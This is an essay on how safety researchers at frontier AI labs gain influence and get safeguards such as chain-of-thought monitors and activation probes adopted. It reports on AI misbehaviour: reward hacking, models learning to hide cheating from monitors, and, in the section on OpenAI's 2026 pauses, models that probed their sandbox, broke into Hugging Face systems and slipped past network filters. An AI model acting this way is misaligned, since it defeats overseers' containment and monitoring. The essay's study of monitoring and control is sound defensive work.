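# Building internal credibility at an AI lab so that safety concerns carry weight

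## How safety decisions are made inside an AI lab

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They employ safety researchers to keep those models from causing harm, and some of these researchers advise their colleagues to gain influence by being useful, accurate and easy to work with. They hope to build internal credibility, which is the belief among a lab's decision makers (the people with authority to approve or block a given change) that a person's warnings are accurate and their proposals workable. Critics reply that this credibility has little effect once safety conflicts with the lab's interests, and that people who spend years building it may come to serve the lab's aims instead of changing them, which sociologists call co-optation. Labs have many decision makers, and much of the argument depends on how they divide up the work.

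A lab's safety team does several jobs. Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could match people at almost any mental task) tests new models for dangerous abilities, writes the safety report that comes out with a release, and researches methods that later models may need. It also develops safeguards, which are technical measures such as monitors, filters or changes in training that make a model less likely to cause harm. Other teams share the work. For instance, a separate team tests how persuasive the models are, and in late 2025 the security team was hiring engineers to guard against models that might act against the company from inside.

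Two members of the AGI safety team have given unusually detailed accounts of how it deals with the rest of the company. Neel Nanda spoke to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, in July 2025, and his manager, Rohin Shah, did so that December. Nanda, who previously worked at Anthropic, runs the mechanistic interpretability team, which studies models' inner workings to explain their behavior. Shah is head of AGI safety and alignment and has worked in the field since 2017, according to Wiblin's summary of the second interview.

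Nanda and Shah were both still at DeepMind after those interviews, but the company's leadership has since changed, so the interviews describe how things worked under the previous management. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote with Smith and six other colleagues in December 2025, describes his team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of more direct use. Shah was still a DeepMind researcher in September 2026, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, after model delays and a string of departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads DeepMind from California and is under pressure to deliver quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in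 race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

These accounts also come from interested parties. Nanda and Shah are paid by the company they describe, both used the interviews to recruit, and Nanda's main example of successful influence from within is his own boss. Few outsiders can check any of their claims.

### Many decision makers

Nanda said he was describing big organisations in general, not DeepMind in particular. A startup can roughly be treated as one mind pursuing one goal, because everybody knows everybody and can follow what is going on, but this stops working past a thousand people or so. In a larger company, the leaders delegate authority to many decision makers, and other people, called stakeholders, are responsible for protecting particular things the company needs, such as the product's speed or the stability of its code. People fairly low in the hierarchy settle some questions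 themselves. If a question is important enough, or they can't agree, it goes up to more and more senior people until it reaches someone who can decide. That person is busy and relies on advisers, so the most contested safety proposals tend to go to the people with the least time to study them.

Nobody in this arrangement has the job of looking for safety work that the company has missed. Nanda now thinks he was badly wrong to assume that a lab would adopt, without his help, any safety measure that was good for business and reject any that was bad for business, leaving a safety team with hardly anything to do. Companies, he says, "are not efficient markets internally". Many people in financial markets do nothing but hunt for overlooked opportunities, while companies generally have nobody who does that for the company as a whole. Machine-learning people also tend to fix the problems in front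 of them and distrust predictions about later ones. Nanda finds that habit sensible in many contexts, but some safety problems are subtle and slow to fix, so work on them has to start early. As a result, there is useful safety work that no one would oppose but no one is doing.

Rob Wiblin, who hosted both interviews, raised the objection to Nanda that a company will fund safety work anyway if it improves the product. Nanda agreed, but said the company will do so late and in a hurry, when it is unwilling to try anything unproven. The standard fix is to add fine-tuning data, extra training examples that demonstrate the right behaviour. He thinks this often works but would not work for a model that had learnt to deceive. So he wants other tools ready beforehand, such as monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

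That seems right, and it explains why a safety team can achieve a good deal without winning any arguments. But it doesn't help much with proposals that someone inside the company objects to.

### One model and about a hundred constraints

Shah describes Google's Gemini as a single set of weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds, running on a single stack of serving software. It has to follow instructions, behave safely, run fast, handle many languages, and meet many other requirements, which Shah guesses number about a hundred in all. These requirements interact, so a team that changes the training to make the model safer may make it worse at something that seems unrelated to safety. In one of his examples, somebody adds a dataset in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, and the dataset has to be removed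 because the model does worse on an unrelated measure.

Because every change needs this much checking, DeepMind can manage only a few safety improvements at a time out of the many it could make. From outside, that can look like hostility. Shah thinks that people who worry about AI mostly see themselves as the labs' adversaries, and that they would do better to treat a lab as apathetic. On this model a lab won't fight a good proposal and won't go looking for one either, so somebody has to spell out exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else. He doesn't believe DeepMind is literally apathetic. It has had an AGI safety team since well before he joined, he points out, when it had no need to spend the money. (This is thin evidence of how much it cares, since a research team may cost a company far less than a delayed launch.)

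The history of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, fits Shah's picture fairly well. He says DeepMind didn't try to prevent jailbreaking at first because its staff didn't think the models were capable enough for serious misuse. For a while, outside researchers took the ease of jailbreaking as a sign that the labs were bad at controlling their models. Once DeepMind's staff thought serious misuse was possible, they began working on the problem and wanted all the outside research they could get. They hadn't opposed the work before then, but they didn't start it until they shared the outsiders' concern.

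Someone at the lab defends each constraint, so the number of people who must agree to a safeguard depends on where in the system it sits. For example, a filter that reads the model's finished text and blocks harmful answers doesn't change the weights, so the teams that trained the model have little reason to object. The filter's makers still have to show that it is inexpensive to run, doesn't delay replies and doesn't disrupt ordinary users. But Shah says that staff can aim such filters at specific prompts and update them fairly easily, and Nanda also expects them to meet less resistance.

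Safety changes are harder to make when they reach further into the system. Nanda imagines a "Golden Rule Gemini", named after Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model in which researchers amplified one internal concept until the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. If his team found the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini and wanted to keep it switched on, this would take very little extra computation. But someone would have to add code to the finely tuned software that runs the model, which many other teams use. Those teams would all need to find out whether the addition affected them, and some would object merely because it might. A change to the network's architecture, or basic design, would involve the serving teams, the teams that run pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and practically everyone else.

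A change to the weights has a similar reach, since all hundred requirements depend on them. Small post-training datasets are a partial exception. Shah says they are among the easier things to adopt, as long as they don't affect the other measures. He also warns that filters can't solve everything, so some safety problems will need a change to the weights, the kind of change that the most people can block.

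### Technical decisions and strategic ones

The decisions discussed so far are technical ones about which safeguard to adopt and in what form. Labs also make strategic decisions about whether to release a model, how fast to go and how much computing power to give safety work. The safety team has a good deal of freedom over its own research, as Nanda says. It needs other people's consent to put a safeguard into the product, and it has an advisory role in release decisions.

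Shah's team can't veto the training or launch of a model it thinks is unsafe, which is what listeners most often asked him about. If he sees a problem, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan, who began as head of safety and by late 2025 was co-leading Gemini's post-training. If she agrees, she recommends to the next level up that the model not be launched. If Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees, his decision prevails.

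Shah rather disliked the question because it assumes that the safety team and the company are opponents, which he considers an unhealthy way to run anything. He sees his job as giving decision makers the information they need to decide well. This is a fair description of a company whose people want the same thing but disagree about the facts. It is less helpful when everyone accepts the facts and the leadership would still rather launch, because the adviser has already provided the information and the role offers no other way to influence the decision.

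Shah's remarks suggest where that case might arise. He says that launch schedules matter a great deal, and that once a company has a model, it wants to release it to the public as soon as possible. Safety staff can insist on some time for their tests, "but it's not an infinite amount". A delay conflicts with something the people in charge actively want, so "apathy" isn't quite the right word for their attitude. Computing power raises the same difficulty. Shah expects safety research to keep pace even if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, so long as the lab is willing to devote computing power to it, which is a major strategic decision.

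Labs can make some strategic decisions in advance and let a measurement trigger them. Before any launch, DeepMind tests whether a model will help write suicide notes or incite violence, and Shah says that bad enough results stop the launch. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for more extreme dangers. Nanda recalls that when Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattack skills, the company worked on countermeasures before the model reached the level at which the framework calls for them. In these cases, the safety team's technical findings influence strategic decisions, but they may not sway a determined leadership. Shah thinks a company can always get out of a published commitment if it wants to, and he cites Anthropic's softening of the wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a change he approves of.

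Other strategic decisions never pass through a test. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. A better test would not resolve a dispute like that. Some pressures also come from outside the company. In September, 凤凰网 reported that Shah and Dragan, two of the most influential safety people at DeepMind, had published an essay about a worrying decline in the transparency of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They looked beyond persuasion inside any one lab, arguing that competition could weaken labs' incentive to do better and that regulation could play a part.

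### Three roles

Wiblin also asked Nanda about a sceptical view he had heard from Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluation group METR. She thought that many technical people join labs hoping to influence management's decisions, but then spend their days on research and lack the time or the particular skills to persuade an organisation. Nanda agreed that there was some truth in this. He thought that joining a lab because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing but works much better with a plan, and he described three roles that a plan might aim for.

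One role is to be very good at navigating the organisation, which means knowing who decides what, who else has to agree, and when to escalate a question. Another is to be a trusted technical adviser, whom decision makers consult because they see that person as competent and free of an ideological agenda. Nanda puts Shah in this second role. The adviser has to say when a claim is scaremongering, so that people listen when something really is concerning. The two roles overlap, since even a pure expert must understand the bureaucracy, and both take time away from research.

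According to Nanda, most of the people who affect safety at DeepMind are researchers and engineers who supply a small number of senior people with evidence and code. They show that a technique works, lower its cost, check it for side effects, or build it themselves, because a decision maker finds it far easier to accept finished code than to find engineers for a promising idea. Shah's hiring needs also changed over the year or two before his interview. He came to need people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who would look for the ideal method and write a paper about it.

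Internal credibility means something slightly different in each role. The navigator needs a little credibility with many stakeholders, while the adviser needs a lot with a few powerful ones. An engineer three levels down can largely rely on Shah's or Dragan's credibility, which is efficient but makes the engineer's influence depend on theirs. In every role, credibility depends on what particular people believe, so it can be lost when they leave their posts. Anyone who had spent years earning Hassabis's confidence had to convince a new chief from August 2026.

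## Earning trust and getting a safeguard adopted

Nanda's advice on winning that credibility and using it to get a safeguard into a product can be summarized as five steps: giving calibrated warnings, starting from a problem colleagues already have, checking the safeguard against the four things decision makers care about, handing over finished code, and doing all this before anyone asks. Nanda mentioned these steps at different points in a long conversation, without numbering them, but they fit together as a procedure.

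### Calibrated warnings

A researcher who gives calibrated warnings describes each problem as no more or less serious than the evidence suggests. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people in AI safety sometimes think they must "hype everything up as dangerous" or nobody will listen. He thinks hype makes people less likely to listen, so he wants safety staff to say so when they see scaremongering.

A busy manager who can't check a technical claim has to judge it by how the person's earlier claims turned out. If a researcher's first ten alarms came to nothing, the manager learns very little from the eleventh, even if it is true.

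Nanda tries to follow the rule himself. He refuses to say publicly how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is or when he expects AGI, because people would give his numbers too much weight. He points out that being good at interpretability doesn't make him good at forecasting. He also warns against anything that would ruin the safety community's credibility if AGI turned out to be more than five years away.

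Researchers build their track records on small, frequent problems. Being right about forty bugs shows colleagues that a researcher is careful, but it is much weaker evidence that the researcher can foresee a rare disaster. It is also easy to tell a manager that a fear is exaggerated, because managers like to hear that. A record of calibration is therefore worth more if it includes some unwelcome warnings that proved correct.

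### A problem colleagues already have

Nanda's example of common ground is reward hacking, in which a model games its training objective, for instance by passing a coding test without solving the problem. Developers dislike this because it makes the product worse. One remedy is to monitor the model's chain of thought for signs of cheating. The same kind of monitor could later look for deception or sabotage, which worry safety researchers more.

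Nanda (2025), in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, argued for monitoring cheating first because the people who maintain a lab's code have to agree to add the monitor, and they will want a reason other than "preventing sci-fi scheming AIs" unless the evidence is very good. More powerful stakeholders also have to see some benefit for themselves. He noted that OpenAI's staff had used chain-of-thought monitoring because they didn't like reward hacking.

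Once the monitor is running, the safety team has allies who want to keep it, data on how well it works and a chance to make it cheaper. The team can then propose an addition to something the company already does, which Nanda finds much easier than proposing a new component. He thinks allies are worth having even if their goals have little to do with safety.

This plan depends on the company agreeing to the later addition, and a company that has already solved its own problem may see no need for it. The two purposes can also conflict. A team that only wants less cheating may train the model against the monitor, and the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The team would then see fewer flags, but the safety researchers could no longer rely on that reasoning to show what the model was doing.

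### Four tests

According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model consider four things about a safeguard. The first is whether it solves a problem they care about. The second is its side effects, such as damage to the model's performance. The third is the cost of running it, which is close to nothing for some extra fine-tuning data and very high for a large language model that reads every request. The fourth is the work needed to implement it, including how many other teams must change or check their code. Nanda thinks academics often miss the side effects, and that many papers on monitors never check how often the monitor reacts to ordinary users.

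Suppose, for example, that a model receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of those. If the monitor also wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, it will flag about 100,000 of them a day, and only about one flag in 1,100 will be correct. The lab can't block every flagged request without annoying many customers, and it can't have people read them all. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless requests, there would be about 1,000 wrong flags a day, and about one flag in 12 would be correct.

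A hundredfold improvement in a monitor is hard to get, but the lab could keep the 1% monitor and have a costlier model recheck whatever it flags. Say the costlier model detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags about 86 of the 90 harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags about 100 of the 100,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the final flags are correct. The lab misses about four more harmful requests than before, but it runs the costlier model on only 1% of its traffic.

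Google DeepMind has built something similar for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which Shah and Nanda co-wrote, describes probes trained to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks, whose requests closely resemble those of security professionals. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Gemini computes these anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run, while having an equally capable model read every request could double the cost of the service.

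The team's scoring rule is a good guide to what matters in production. When setting the probe's threshold, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They counted a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question as less bad than a miss.

The probe they chose wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. On the invented service, that rate of wrong flags would still mean about 70,000 a day. So the researchers also tried using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. With about 8% of cases sent to Flash, the pair made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. At another setting, the pair did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

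The same results suggest that the invented example is too optimistic. Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions, and a cheap monitor will tend to forward requests that look suspicious. If the more expensive model in the example wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless requests it received, it would raise about 14,000 false flags instead of 100.

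Kramár and colleagues also found a failure that an academic test on short prompts would not have revealed. An existing type of probe missed about 10% of short attacks but 88% of those placed inside very long prompts. Training it on long prompts fixed this, but at 22 times the training cost, so the team redesigned the probe to make a harmful passage stand out in a lot of harmless text. The chosen version missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

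The probe did much worse when another model disguised the attacks as stories, missing 42% of them. The team acknowledged that its methods do little to stop attackers who adapt, but DeepMind still used the findings in a live deployment. A safeguard can therefore pass the four tests and still leave a good part of the problem unsolved.

### Finished code

Nanda's fourth step is to build the safeguard first and submit it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that the code's owners can inspect and accept. The safety team then does most of the implementation work, and the owners get something they can test.

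Testing a safeguard is a large part of the work. Shah told Wiblin that staff who implement safeguards still need research skills, because they have to build good evaluations and avoid tuning the safeguard to pass only those evaluations. Nanda's colleagues have set up a small engineering team to speed up everyone's research, and he thinks a good engineer can contribute there without knowing much about machine learning.

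### Managed crises

The last step is to start work on a safeguard before anyone asks for it. Nanda cited the saying that the way to change policy is to wait for a crisis, and said he would much rather have good solutions ready when safety problems appear. Because a safety team can choose most of its own research, it can start now on something it expects others to find urgent in six or twelve months.

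Nanda sees risk frameworks as a way to create "managed crises" on the company's own terms. The company agrees in advance on a dangerous ability, a test for it, and the safeguards needed if a model reaches a given threshold. It also sets an early warning somewhat below that threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyberattack warning created such a crisis, getting people at DeepMind to work on countermeasures before anything bad had happened. DeepMind's framework now also covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers wouldn't accept. Nanda expects such theoretical risks to become easier to add as the evidence for them grows.

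OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability while it is still in development, even if the company has no plans to release it. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards for new models. OpenAI's leadership can reject these recommendations, so adopting a safeguard still depends on leadership's willingness to act.

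### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI staff were trying out a model internally that could work alone for long periods. They had told it to post some results only on Slack, the company's chat service. It spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have contained it, and then posted the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access after incidents like this, which its earlier tests had not captured. It turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time.

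A worse incident happened in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this as one reason for OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The other reason was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

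On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the network's filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

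During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, the company said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

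In November, OpenAI described the whole system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞 summarised. OpenAI's strongest models now keep attacking the containment to find its weak points. A central control room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

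The timing suggests that the incidents, rather than credible staff, brought this about, and OpenAI itself cites them. Before July, its monitoring didn't cover every training run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, OpenAI accepted monitoring that needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. A well-liked researcher is unlikely to have got that in June by asking. There was outside pressure too, including a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which TechSpot mentioned in its report on the September pause.

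The incidents don't fully explain OpenAI's new monitoring, though. OpenAI already monitored its coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, so it could expand an existing system. The new monitoring starts with classifiers that use little compute to read a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to systems that use more, much like the design DeepMind had published in January. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra in August because it had judged that the model might have reached a threshold. This is the kind of managed crisis Nanda describes.

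Most likely, the incidents made OpenAI act and determined how much it would spend, while earlier technical work shaped what it did. Nanda had hoped for something like this in his 2025 talk. He said that after the next ChatGPT scandal, someone at OpenAI might show that monitoring could fix the problem, which would give the company a tool it could adapt for more serious risks. But he also says that if people have to scramble for a fix, the safety team has in some sense failed at its job. By that standard, OpenAI's safety staff either hadn't seen the gaps before July or hadn't been able to get them closed.

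### Safety work or product work

Some people in the safety community complain that work like this is really capabilities work, which makes models more powerful or useful without making them safer. Nanda doesn't accept usefulness as a criticism. He says the goal of safety is to have models do what people want, and that customers will pay for that. He would sooner criticise safety work that has no path to being useful, with exceptions for work such as evaluations, which helps in a different way. He judges a project by whether it advances safety more than it advances general capability.

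The test is easy to apply to a monitor for deception, which passes, or to faster serving software, which doesn't. It is harder to apply to OpenAI's work on its long-running model. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. This training improves safety, but it is also what a customer would want, and it may encourage people to let the model run alone for longer, which is how the problem arose. Nobody has a unit for comparing these effects, and the people who apply the test are usually the ones who want to do the project. The test seems more useful as a question to ask before starting a project than as a defence of it afterwards.

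### Influence over strategy

All five steps are about getting a safeguard adopted. They don't resolve Beth Barnes's doubt that researchers can steer management's decisions. She thinks steering them takes specialised skill in talking to everyone and building a consensus. According to the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, she also thinks many researchers would have more freedom outside the companies.

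Nanda replied that most of his colleagues don't need that skill, because they support a few senior people who have it. He said his team is much better placed than any outsider to get a technique into Gemini, because it can work with the models directly, knows which evaluations people care about and can write the code. He advises outsiders to aim for results convincing enough that a lab's safety team will take them further, and to talk to lab staff throughout a project, as METR and Redwood Research do.

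This is a good answer about safeguards, but most of what Barnes said still stands on strategy, because under it a handful of people do the persuading and everyone else supports them. An engineer who joins a lab to write monitors can reasonably expect some of them to run, but one who joins hoping to slow a launch is relying on Shah or Dragan, or on their counterparts elsewhere.

Research on a related profession supports some of her pessimism. Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to make ethics a priority in companies that revolved around product launches. Their companies rewarded people for meeting numerical targets, but they had trouble quantifying ethics. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the knowledge and relationships they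 relied on. The researchers concluded that individuals took on great personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

The study covers people's experience of the work, not how often they succeeded. Safety researchers at a frontier lab may also have more standing than the ethics staff did, and their concerns are easier to quantify. Product teams already understand false alarm rates, while fairness and dignity are harder to measure. Nanda's advice helps less with reorganisations. Finished code can survive a reorganisation if somebody still maintains it, but researchers often lose the standing they had with a particular manager.

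## Raising concerns inside the lab or in public

Some safety researchers think their lab is wrong to race towards more capable AI at all. They can't settle that disagreement by writing code, so they have to persuade people. They can talk to a decision maker, write an internal memo, post in a company-wide channel, comment publicly or sign an open letter, roughly in order from least to most exposure.

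A private conversation works well for a specific problem because the decision maker can change course without backing down in front of others, and the researcher can be blunt. Shah would raise a worry about a launch with Dragan this way. But most staff don't have that kind of access to decision makers, and a private conversation doesn't show colleagues with the same worry that they aren't alone.

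A memo reaches more people and gives them an argument they can check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote one for his colleagues in autumn 2025 and published an adapted version, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), about a month later. It is a good example of a calibrated warning because Hubinger called most current language models pretty well aligned before explaining why he was still very worried about later ones. He thanked 19 people for discussion and comments, including Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so at least one very senior person had a chance to dispute the argument before outsiders read it.

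A post in a company-wide channel is quicker, and product teams see it as well as safety staff. How much it harms the writer seems to depend on the lab. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote in 2025 that a decades-long global moratorium would be better than the present course. The employee also wrote that saying such things inside the company didn't do the speaker much harm, but didn't expect that to be true elsewhere.

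Outsiders see none of this and hear only public remarks and letters. People who sign a letter also learn where their counterparts at rival companies stand. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one urging limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they argued that the government's pressure on the companies could work only while nobody knew what the others would do. But when hundreds of people have to agree on the wording, it tends to be vague.

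### The dispute between Nanda, Soares and Ngo

The Anthropic employee was replying to a post by Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Bagiński and Buteau argued that lab staff who would prefer an international ban on AGI to the current race should say so publicly. They didn't ask these people to resign or even to stop competing, since an employee can try to win the race and still support a rule that would stop everybody.

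Their main reason was that governments are unlikely to agree on a ban until its potential supporters know about one another, and every expert who keeps quiet makes support look smaller than it is. They also wanted the safety community to be deeply sceptical of people who join labs and don't speak out. Outsiders can't tell a quiet employee who hopes to reduce the risk from one who wants an interesting, well-paid job.

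Nanda disagreed with the aim as well as the method. He didn't think a ban was remotely feasible politically, or that alignment was so hard that every less drastic plan was doomed. He expected that if he publicly called for a ban, either nobody would notice or he would annoy people at the lab and find it harder to influence them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, was already saying similar things, so Nanda doubted that a handful of lab researchers would add much. He said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, were willing to ask for everyone, including themselves, to be shut down.

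Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book calling for a global halt, thought that a dozen respected people at one lab would be enough to start making that view acceptable there. He said several elected officials had remarked to him that the labs weren't asking governments to stop everyone. He thought speaking out was worthwhile even if a ban wasn't feasible, because policymakers who understood how worried the experts were would make somewhat saner decisions.

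Nanda and Soares disagreed less than it first appeared about changing a lab's internal culture, and their remaining difference was over well-known researchers who give interviews. Nanda suggested writing a memo and sharing the most convincing examples of alarming model behaviour in popular internal channels. He pointed out that capabilities staff don't keep track of what their safety colleagues say in public, so a comment on the company's Slack is more likely to reach them. Soares agreed that an honest and courageous attempt to change the culture from inside was probably better than a public statement, at least for a little-known researcher.

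Nanda said that a large company lets employees talk to journalists if it trusts them not to cause embarrassing headlines. Its communications staff often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and an employee who causes trouble loses permission to do the next one. So Nanda says only things he believes, and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile within those limits. He thinks listeners should assume that anyone representing a big company isn't fully speaking their mind. But he admitted, with some sadness, that people who took his 80,000 Hours interview as his full opinion might draw some wrong conclusions. Anyone who uses the interview as evidence about DeepMind should allow for the limits on what he could say.

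Soares thought this was too much to give up. People who hear hours of cheerful talk about alignment techniques may conclude that the scientists have things under control. He wanted researchers only to add a friendly aside, before or after the technical discussion, that the whole situation is crazy and it would be better to stop. He compared this to Cato's habit of ending speeches by calling for the destruction of Carthage. He thought that if a lab withdrew a researcher's permission to speak over such a remark, working there was probably much worse than the researcher's next best option. But he suggested contesting the first warning before leaving, because it might come from bureaucratic habit, and a good argument might change the policy.

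Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into a media policy. Press officers don't choose safeguards or approve launches, so their caution is weak evidence of how the people who do will behave. He wasn't worried about being fired, since a lab that fired someone for speaking out would risk creating a martyr, but he feared that senior leaders would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and become harder to influence. When a commenter asked how likely this was, he said it had surely happened to some extent already, given the waves of safety departures at OpenAI and what people there saw as an attempted coup.

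This is Nanda's best argument, because the harm would fall partly on colleagues who had never said anything. It is also very hard to check. A leader who has stopped taking safety staff seriously is unlikely to say so, and researchers who want to avoid an awkward conversation can tell themselves they are protecting the team.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said he had once agreed with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. He now saw fear of bad publicity as a kind of herd behaviour, in which very few people act on their own beliefs and nearly everyone watches what everyone else is watching. If that's right, a researcher who keeps quiet about an opinion to seem reasonable helps make that opinion seem unreasonable. Ngo thought that trying to gain influence internally achieves very little in the long term and may even strengthen the taboo. He recalled a vague fear of speaking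 publicly while at OpenAI, even when he hardly minded whether he stayed. He suggested looking for things to say that a company could punish only by being obviously unjust, so that even the punishment would help the cause.

Ngo's main example was Washington, where he said the change in opinion after ChatGPT had overtaken quiet efforts to influence AI policy. Another commenter objected that ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do, so the example shows people responding to evidence, not to a few brave individuals. I find that objection persuasive about Washington, but it doesn't address Ngo's account of his own fear.

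### Safetywashing

Soares also worried that labs use alignment research as an excuse for continuing with dangerous work. Critics call this safetywashing, which means using safety work or safety staff to make a lab look more responsible than it is. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt Ellen, 2024) gives safetywashing as one of four reasons not to take a safety job at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The others are that safety methods can't keep up with the complexity of the models, that safety research also helps to build products, and that competition changes what a lab asks its staff to do. Ellen thinks looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, so a safety researcher can do harm just by working there, even without doing anything wrong.

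One commenter on Ellen's post replied that somebody else would take the job, probably someone less skilled and less concerned about safety, and that the lab would still get nearly all the benefit to its image. The commenter also thought that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so removing the people who argue that AI could kill everyone would leave the rest less worried. Ellen answered that this argument considers one person's decision, when the real question is what a whole community endorses. He thought many people would realise something was wrong if organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending jobs at the labs. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that working at a lab, even in a role outside safety, could be the best step for some of the organisation's readers.

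Soares similarly thought that if all the alignment researchers resigned at once, citing the madness of the race, policymakers would be much more likely to take notice. Nanda expected less from this. Much of ordinary post-training tries to get a model to do what people want when that is hard to specify, including work on reward hacking and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users). Most people who do this work don't think much about AGI and wouldn't resign, and a lab could easily present their work to a policymaker as alignment research.

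Nanda is probably right that a lab would still have something to show politicians after a walkout. But if policymakers can't tell product work from research on the most serious dangers, they depend heavily on hearing from people who can. So while his reply weakens the case for leaving, it also gives those people more reason to speak. Neither side offered any measure of how much a safety team helps a lab recruit, lobby or sell.

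### Lab staff speak out in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list made on July 28 (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Nanda, Shah, Hubinger and Leo Gao of OpenAI all signed by name. Gao had written under Bagiński and Buteau's post that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe seemed really bad. He had described himself there as "repeatedly loud" on the subject, and was evidently still employed at OpenAI when he signed the statement.

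The more than 1,100 signatures were for a much milder request than the one Nanda considered, so they don't refute Nanda's guess of 50. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

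Signing was also unusually safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, as did Dragan. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording. An open letter can therefore be both the most public way to raise a concern and one of the least risky. Even so, 267 of the signers, nearly one in four, withheld their names, which suggests that the fear Ngo described was still common, though some may have had reasons unrelated to their employer.

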